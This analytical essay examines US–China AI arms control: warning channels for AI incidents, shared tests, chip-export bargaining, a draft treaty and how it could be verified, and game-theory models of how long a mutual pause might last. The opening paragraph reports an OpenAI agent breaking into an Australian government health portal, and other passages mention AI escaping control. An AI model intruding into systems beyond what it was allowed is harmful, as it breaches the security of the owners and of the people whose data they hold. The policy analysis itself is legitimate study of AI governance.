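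American reporting rules are too slow for one government to warn another about an AI accident in time, because the company has to report the accident first. California gives companies 15 days in most cases and New York will give them 72 hours, but an intrusion can spread within minutes. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

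A warning also has to be believable, because an attacker would have reason to claim an accident too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of serious intrusions are deliberate and the rest are accidents, and that a country responsible for an accident calls the victim within an hour 90 per cent of the time. If attackers call only half the time, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 12 per cent after a call, and if no call comes, it rises to about 56 per cent. If attackers always call, the chance rises to about 22 per cent after a call, so the call gives the victim no reassurance.

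The caller therefore needs to hand over something an attacker would want to withhold, such as the agent's logs or the means of shutting it down. That information could also reveal how a company's systems work. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect such details.

Earlier hotlines give some reason to doubt that an AI channel would work in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel staffed by engineers might work better, since they could exchange routine reports and get used to each other before a crisis.

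### Shared tests and access controls

Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. In the Caixin column, Gilad Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Reddy suggests that the two countries could agree on methods for measuring how well a model can attack computer networks, for testing sandboxes and for deciding which incidents to report. Framework 3.0 supports cooperation on evaluation methods, and Bessent has spoken of exchanging them, so they may be the easiest topic to add.

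Each government could adopt the same test and still draw its own conclusions from the results. A shared test could be useful later, because a treaty limiting dangerous capabilities would need an agreed way to measure them. But good tests for hacking ability are also a guide to building it, and neither government will want to show the other its hardest tests.

Reddy also suggests controlling who may use the most capable models. Companies would check customers' identities before giving them access to strong hacking tools and would monitor what they did. American companies already run such programmes. These controls are hard to apply to open-weight models, since anyone can run a downloaded model without identifying themselves, so Chinese companies would have to adjust the most.

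### Trading chip controls for a slowdown

Goldstein and Salib propose throttling China's AI industry unless China accepts a mutual slowdown. Their plan depends on whether China believes the threat and on what happens to the controls afterwards.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China values racing freely at 10, racing under a severe cut in chips at 4, and a mutual slowdown with the controls lifted at 7. If *q* is the chance that Washington would carry out the threat, refusing is worth

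10*q*′ + 4*q*, where *q*′ = 1 − *q*

or 10 − 6*q*. China does better to agree when *q* is above one half. If the controls stayed in place after a deal, the slowdown might be worth only 3 to China. It would then refuse even if it were certain that the threat was real.

The approval of H200 sales made the threat of tighter export controls hard to believe, and American chip companies have reason to lobby for exports. Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, according to Lawfare. The November rule on remote access shows that Washington is willing to tighten controls. Washington also gave up some of its leverage by imposing the rule without asking for anything in return, though it could still offer to lift the rule.

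The leverage may shrink with time, because China would concede less to regain access to American chips as it came to need them less. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is developing its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind. Trump used the same point to argue for selling older chips, saying that China will make them itself if the United States does not sell them.

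AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a middle course in which the United States would tie the quality of the chips it exports to the quality of those China can make, keeping its advantage in compute roughly constant. This would give negotiators terms they could adjust in small steps, though it is not a plan for restraint. Washington could allow slightly better chips for each limit that China accepted and withdraw them after a breach. The atomic talks of 1946 lacked reversible steps of that kind. Chips already delivered would be harder to withdraw, so Washington could mainly restrict future deliveries.

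### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office.

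Beijing could object that Amodei's coalition is a closed circle, but it could not easily say that of the G20, which includes China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The G20 is also small enough to negotiate faster than the UN. Britain is a more plausible host than the United States or China. It held the first international AI safety summit in 2023, where both countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

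That declaration did not lead either country to slow down, and the compact could easily fail to do so too. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could strike out anything he considered "globalist regulation" and Xi could strike out anything that resembled inspection. Human oversight is the easiest part to agree on, because both presidents already say they favour it. Disclosure and independent checks would change more. American companies have begun to accept both at home, while China would have to let outsiders assess models that its own rules do not cover before release. Burnham wants countries to agree international principles before Britain passes a law, so Britain will be asking others for commitments that it has not yet made binding on itself.

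## How a limit on AI development could be checked

The most detailed public draft of a treaty to limit AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. The institute wants nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which it thinks could take decades. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has 15 articles, many of which borrow from earlier arms treaties. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto, and would bring in other countries over time.

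### The draft agreement

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums that chips perform. The draft has three bands:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

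These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

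Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At a realistic speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Companies would still own their chips, whereas the American plan of 1946 would have given the atomic plants to an international authority.

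A cap on computing would soon lose its effect if developers kept finding more efficient methods. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, help people train it outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project that was heading for superintelligence, whether or not the host country had signed.

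Scher and colleagues imagine governments reaching this point in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, and would start tracking chips. They would then tell each other confidentially about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test the checks before the treaty took effect. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

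In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting companies and financial markets, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues think a race would be worse in this respect too, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also concede that no government is ready to sign.

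### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four parts in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A verifier has to establish that a state's declared AI work is what the state says it is, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A state that cheats carefully will exploit whichever part is weakest. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations in known data centres but only 30 per cent in hidden ones, the state would use a hidden one and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

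The study describes six layers of checks: whistleblowers, interviews, spying, security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Each layer could in principle cover all four parts by itself. But the study deals with work that occupies thousands of chips for months, while monitoring under the draft treaty starts at 16 chips, so the methods might be good enough for a looser treaty but not for this one.

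### Counting chips from the factory

The simplest check is to record each advanced chip when it is made and track it to a declared building. Inspectors would need to watch only a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own supply chain is growing, so inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories as well.

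Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying more on checks on chips than on searches for secret data centres. A developer may be able to spread one training run over several sites, and a chip is harder to replace than a building.

Records of new chips could start almost at once. Chips already sold are harder to track, because sales records do not cover smuggled ones. If China has smuggled in only as many chips as Epoch AI's lowest estimate, hiding 1 per cent of them would give it 2,900 H100s, enough to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four days. Computers at known locations could check where future chips are by sending them signals and timing the replies, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, and current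 chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government from doing so.

Counting a rival's chips reveals how much computing power it has and roughly where, but nothing about its models. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar level of exposure under START I, when they told each other where their missiles were.

### Chips and uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium, which the American consultants of 1946 built their plan around. Chips are in one way easier to track than nuclear material, because a factory can give each chip a serial number, while the operator of a plutonium plant can only measure the material, with some error.

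In other ways, uranium is easier to monitor than chips. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is, and a swab may show what a plant did long before the inspection. The same chip can run a chatbot for customers one day and train a banned model the next, and it keeps no lasting record of either unless someone has equipped it to. Physics also fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while the number of chips needed to train a given model falls every year. Chip records therefore work well for identifying who could break a limit, but they are a poor way to detect actual violations.

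### Finding data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has its own electrical substation and gives off enough heat for satellites to detect. For groups of different sizes, the table shows how quickly they could reach the draft's two thresholds, when Scher and colleagues would expect all of them to have been found, and how much satellites would help.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | All found by | Use of satellites |
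|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

Satellite monitoring is possible today and reveals little that a rival could not already see. It is less useful for sites of about 1,000 H100s and doesn't help with smaller ones, although someone with only 100 H100s could break the ban within about four months. For these smaller sites, inspectors would need sales records, interviews and tip-offs. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to gather every group of more than 16 H100s into declared buildings, but under the plan behind the table, the smallest groups are not expected to be found until the second year.

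### Going inside

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras and seals to show whether any had been removed. Nuclear inspectors already do much the same. The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals in place around the world. However, these visits would not show what the chips were being used for.

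Visits also reveal more than satellites do. Inspectors would see how a rival arranges and cools its machines, and some of those machines belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The draft allows less physical access to such sites and more automatic monitoring. Either government might find even that hard to accept. Iran's experience in 2025 would not reassure them, because air forces bombed plants that inspectors had been visiting almost daily.

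The draft provides for up to 20 surprise inspections of undeclared sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council must agree to each one, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it. The veto is a serious weakness in a treaty between two rivals, although using it would look suspicious, and under the draft both countries are expected to go on spying on each other.

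### Finding out what a chip is computing

Checking what chips are used for is the hardest part, because a data centre that runs chatbots legally may have the same chips as one that trains a banned model. One approach is to have the chips record what they do. Some chips already have a feature that prevents them from starting with unapproved software, and another that lets two parties run an agreed test on their secret data without either seeing the other's. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried the second feature in a pilot with Anthropic. In principle, these features could show exactly what a chip did while revealing almost nothing else.

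The security features built into AI chips are not yet safe to rely on. In 2020 researchers led by a graduate student broke the protection on a certified Intel security chip, and Baker and colleagues expect current AI chips to have flaws that a government could exploit. Software updates could not fix all of these flaws, and replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. Each side would also have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or made.

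Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides could design and examine them together. Sensors could measure how much power the chips use, and inspectors could rerun random parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors would then compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done.

The result would always have a margin of error. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 90 days and inspectors can account for the chips' work to within 5 per cent. Up to 45,000 days of work by a single chip, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could go unexplained. That is nearly four times the draft's limit, at one site in one quarter. The same error would hardly matter if the limit were a thousand times higher.

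A cruder method looks more promising. Inspectors could divide a data centre into small groups of perhaps 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. This would hinder training, because chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. It would have little effect on chips running a model to answer questions, since they send out only text.

Suppose a model's 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, and each group of chips has a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second. That is fast enough to send text, but sending a full set of updates would take more than five hours, and a training run may need thousands of such exchanges. Scher and Thiergart think this limit would require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The limit would work only as long as training needs this much communication, and AI companies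 are publishing ways to reduce it.

If every other method fails, inspectors can watch a country switch off its chips. This works today and protects every secret, but the country loses the use of the chips.

The checks that are ready now tend to be either intrusive or expensive, while those that would protect secrets best need more work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed were years from use, though inspectors with enough access could often do without them. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), methods for monitoring chips were still at the stage of prototypes and demonstrations in August 2026. Until that changes, the two governments face an acute form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a rival's inspectors would need to get close to some of the most valuable software in the world.

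### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 76 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁸⁷). For a secret team of 30, it would be 14 per cent.

To raise these odds, the draft would cancel any contract that stops staff from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against them or their families, and require member countries to offer them asylum. American and Chinese officials would also interview people who have worked on banned topics and check where they work now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only a few hundred may be essential. They think it may be feasible to track a significant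 fraction of the top researchers.

These programmes need no new technology, and they can detect violations of the research ban that counting chips would not reveal. Nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks loyal staff and watches them closely. The researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews, which would help protect secrets but might frighten researchers into silence. Whistleblower protection would probably work better in the United States than in China, where a whistleblower has no free press to turn to and may find it hard to leave.

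Interviews could also expose trade secrets, though limiting the questions to agreed topics would reduce the risk. A harder problem is that AI is taking over more of the research, so projects may need fewer people, which leaves fewer who might report them.

### What gets harder with time

Barnett, who also helped to write the draft treaty, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Most of the political ones, such as companies lobbying or a government refusing to admit inspectors, are reversible, but better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. If a government waits for the politics to improve, the checks may therefore no longer work by then.

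Estimates suggest that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between three and 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, 16 chips could train an equally able one in the same time after about eight years at the lowest rate, or just over two at the highest. The draft's research ban is meant to prevent this, but it would be the hardest part for inspectors to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery.

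Models are also much easier to run than to train. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary external drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody can prove that all of them have been deleted, so inspectors can't verify the destruction of a model as they can that of a missile. If a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to monitor every group of chips able to run it, including groups far too small for satellites to see.

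The draft assumes that the world has not reached this point. It lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. According to Amodei, however, companies were using AI to build its successors by September 2026. If so, the permitted uses of existing models now include some of the activity the treaty was meant to stop. The draft would need much closer monitoring of what models are doing, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider far harder than detecting training.

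Barnett recommends easier steps that governments could take without agreeing to any limit. They could locate existing chips, require tamper-resistant location trackers in new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. The institute behind Barnett's work and both of Scher's treaty studies wants a halt to AI development, so it has reason to present the matter as urgent. But a government that wanted only to slow AI down or test it would need much the same records, so the case for tracking chips early does not depend on wanting a halt.

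### No unit for self-improvement

Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to check than the draft's ban. A missile limit sets how many missiles each side may have, but a speed limit would need an agreed measure of how fast AI is improving itself, and no such measure exists.

Test scores are an unreliable basis for a limit because they depend on the test, as the conflicting measures of China's gap with the United States show. A country could stay within such a limit by neglecting whatever the agreed tests measured. AI's share of the research work is also a poor measure, since a model might write nearly all of a company's code without making its research much faster. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to tell whether a given system could set off dangerous AI development on its own.

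Governments could instead limit something they can count, such as the computing power companies use for research, or the time between finishing one model and using it to help build the next. The second limit is similar to the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. To check it, a foreign inspector would have to know when the model was finished and that nobody inside the company was using it, so the inspector would again face the problem of seeing what the chips are computing.

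The draft treaty avoids part of this difficulty by being stricter. It bans training above a certain size, so inspectors need to count operations rather than judge how much progress a company has made. Similarly, the INF Treaty's complete ban on a class of missiles was easier to check than a limit would have been. But counting training operations misses improvements that come from running a finished model for longer or connecting it to better tools.

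### The case against counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that treaties can count and cap weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (A footnote discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument.)

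They also expect China to cheat, arguing that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while China's leaders would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking machines, software and remote access.

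Dodge and Hochberg are right about inventory, and their point rules out any treaty that relied on counting models. It is a weaker objection to a treaty that counts chips. They describe the supply of chips and chipmaking tools as concentrated, "for the moment", in Western and allied hands, and cite estimates that this could last five to ten years. If the United States can control that supply closely enough to hold China back, it can also use that control to find out where many of the chips go.

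Export controls can work even if they leak, because a rival that gets a tenth of the chips it wants is still far behind. A strict treaty has much less room for error, since even a small hidden stock of chips might be enough to break its limit. The article's evidence of smuggling is therefore a stronger argument against the draft treaty than against export controls. But export controls give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would make chips harder to count later. They also don't slow American companies, so they offer no protection if an American model escapes control.

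### How far the comparison with SALT holds

The largest data centres, like the missile launchers that SALT limited, take a long time to build, are visible to satellites, and are concentrated in a few countries. SALT's promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites, which the draft treaty copies, would carry over directly, as would its joint commission, where each side could ask about a suspicious building.

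SALT II counted every missile as carrying the most warheads its type had been tested with. A similar rule for AI would treat every data centre as if it spent all its time training. The limit would then apply to the total number of chips, and inspectors would not need to check what the chips were doing. This would be extremely expensive because AI data centres, unlike empty missile silos, have a commercial use and serve more than a billion people.

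Small-scale cheating would also matter more with AI chips than it would have with missile silos. Hiding 50 extra silos would have given the Soviet Union about 3 per cent more silos and changed very little. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s is a far smaller share of the world's chips, yet it could exceed the draft's limit in 12 days. Exceeding that limit would not produce superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin of safety. But a lower limit also means that inspectors have to find more small sites.

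Checking a higher limit would be much more like checking SALT. If the ban began at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft's threshold, 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to break it and 100,000 would need about four months. Satellites would spot almost any single site that could break it soon enough to matter. Such a limit would allow more dangerous models than the draft does, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it, much as extra warheads weakened the first SALT agreement. But the two governments could come closer to checking this kind of limit with their current methods than any other kind.

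## How long a mutual AI pause could hold

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarizes the timetable as an agreement in 2029, a pause in 2035 (when AI has reached the level of top human experts) and a restart in 2040. During the pause, large numbers of these expert AI systems would work on alignment.

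Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains why the pause is not longer. Arms treaties tend to lapse within a few decades. The plan also estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state using the hidden remainder would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. These estimates are less certain than the figures suggest, since *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

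The pause could continue past 2040 if alignment remained unsolved, but somebody would have to decide whether to extend it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real decision procedures, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it unclear in general what conditions should end such limits. Two governments that interpreted the same safety evidence differently could suspect each other of stalling or rushing.

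80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they also see a roughly 48 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and the agreement would have roughly even odds of lasting intact from 2029 to 2040. Friedman's main complaint is that the authors mistake a shared interest for a bargain that each side has reason to keep.

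### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when each side would have reason to keep such a bargain. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months, during which both continue safety research. The pause starts when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning but has not yet matched top experts, which is earlier than the pause in Plan A.

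If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower closes the gap in capability, *G*, in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount each month, *a*. It also learns from the leader's published work, products and leaks, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a share of the remaining gap each month, *δ*. At constant speeds, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG* / *a*

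*T* is the catch-up time, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower six months behind needs longer than six months to catch up because it has less and less left to copy. For a catch-up time of 12 months, *u* must be about 3.9, which means that about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the share is 81 per cent.

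The pause stops research on more capable AI but not the building of data centres, so each country's compute keeps doubling every six months. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year, but a secret project that starts later still has more of it. The time such a project needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. Powell's commitment problem arises from shifts in power that both sides can foresee, but here a government that watched only the gap would miss the shift.

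### The price of deterrence

The leader's response window, *w*, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example, so the window equals the catch-up time.

A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and monitoring has to change the result. If inspectors would find a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, they catch it within the window with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). The other side then restarts, and the cheat is left with an open race. A country keeps the bargain if

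2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

which holds when *m* × *w* is at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. The window then has to be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Cost to each country | Worth paying? |
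|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

Deterrence in this sense is weak, because the cheapest sufficient monitoring catches only 32 per cent of breakouts in time at the start of the pause. A government that insisted on catching 90 per cent would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost 5.2 for a gain of 1.5. Gan's pause would never start if it were held to the standard that the United States applied to the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

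### What moves the date

Gan changes one or two inputs at a time to see how long the pause would hold. The entry for equal compute with cheaper monitoring was calculated with Gan's formula for that case.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
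| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has equal compute but is still six months behind | Never starts |
| The same, and monitoring costs half as much | About 5 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan applies a simulated 32 per cent cut to the risk of catastrophe under a joint pause, lowering it from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. They would also have to verify the safety research, but sharing it still helps as long as verification raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent.

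Equal compute has the opposite effect. A follower with as many chips as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.89 months required for the bargain. If the two countries were also equal in capability, any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead, so a pause could work only if a small lead were harmless. The pause could not start if a six-month lead were enough for a decisive advantage, but it would hold until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead were required.

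This is awkward for Plan A, which lets other countries catch up so that nobody monopolises AI. Its five-year pause is also longer than any in the table. But compute grows more slowly under Plan A than in Gan's example, so the catch-up time would shrink more slowly too. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes a rate for the later 2030s at which compute would double roughly every 18 months.

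Gan chose most of the numbers behind the 18.9-month result and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that the follower's own window for responding to a secret advance, such as an American one, stays fixed at 12 months. If that window shrank as compute grew, the pause could end at month 12.4. The direction of each change in the table is more believable than the exact month.

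The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, though the follower's lead might be only temporary. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI better than top experts, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack.

Gan's largest omission is the security a country could lose through what inspectors learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Gan does count the resources that monitoring uses. If each country also lost 0.3 in security by admitting inspectors, a fifth of what it gains from the pause, it would spend at most 1.2 on monitoring, and the pause would hold for about 12 months instead of 18.9.

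### A race with four outcomes

Gan's countries have already agreed to talk about a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere, examines when either country would want one. Their model includes the winner's advantage, *W*, and the cost of losing control, *C*. It also has two parameters that the earlier example of chip controls left out: Δ, the leader's advantage in capability, and *σ*, technological uncertainty, which makes the result of the race less predictable.

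In this model, a pause means developing as cautiously as possible, so a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause or both race, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)). A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

Each state chooses between racing and pausing, so four outcomes are possible. The table shows them for a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with *σ* = 0.2. It covers two cases, one in which the rivals are equal and one in which Δ is 0.2 and the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning.

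| Outcome | Equal rivals | One rival ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | *C* below 0.76 | *C* below 0.70 |
| Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | *C* from 0.70 to 1.57 |
| Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to | *C* from 0.76 to 2.16 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | *C* above 2.16 | *C* above 1.57 |

With equal rivals, the middle range is a stag hunt, and diplomacy can decide the result. In this example, a lead removes that range. The leader becomes willing to pause alone, but the follower joins only if it fears losing control about twice as much as an equal rival would have to (1.57 instead of 0.76).

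The researchers describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all, and find that a higher *σ* favours a pause. In their formulas, however, somebody always wins, so *σ* measures uncertainty about who will win. The states in the model also choose only once, agree on the value of *C*, and cannot cheat in secret. The model therefore shows when a government might want a pause, but not whether it would keep to one.

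They argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, citing polls, warnings from scientists and official action since 2023. Some of that evidence is out of date. For example, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that a moratorium is realistic.

According to Gan, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, works out how much safety rivals choose when they know more or less about each other's capabilities, and how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive winning is. The KU Leuven researchers cite it, along with earlier work, for the view that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. Using an older model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom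 and Carl Shulman found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely.

Inspection reassures each side that the other is keeping the bargain, but it may also show a follower that it is close enough to win. Inspectors would give away less if they reported only whether a site obeyed the rules, rather than how good its models were.

### What a leader can offer

The models have conflicting implications for whether a leader should widen its lead. In Gan's model, a wider lead gives the leader more time to respond to a secret advance. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at AI companies, lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. In the KU Leuven model, however, a moderately wider lead makes the follower more likely to race. A leader could reasonably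 conclude that its lead helps it enforce a pause but gives the other side little reason to accept one.

Both models support leaving the follower with more if it holds back. In the KU Leuven model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes racing less attractive. In Gan's model, each country expects half of the control over the future after an open race and half under a joint pause. If the leader instead expects 55 per cent, the follower has less to gain from the pause, which then holds only until month 10.8. The pause lasts until month 2.9 if the leader expects 60 per cent, and until month 25.7 if it expects 45 per cent.

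Plan A follows this logic by making the resulting AI available to everyone in the world. The United States could likewise offer China access to models, a share of the revenue or security guarantees in return for holding back. But China would have to believe that the United States would still share once it no longer needed Chinese restraint. Giving some of the benefits early, such as chips in monitored data centres, would make the offer more believable, but it would also leave the United States less time to respond if China broke the agreement.

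### Answering a breach

The pause Gan describes depends on each government's threat to resume development if it finds its rival cheating. This threat is believable in the main example because an open race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Those payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 20 per cent if one does, which are lower risks than the AI Futures Project assumes.

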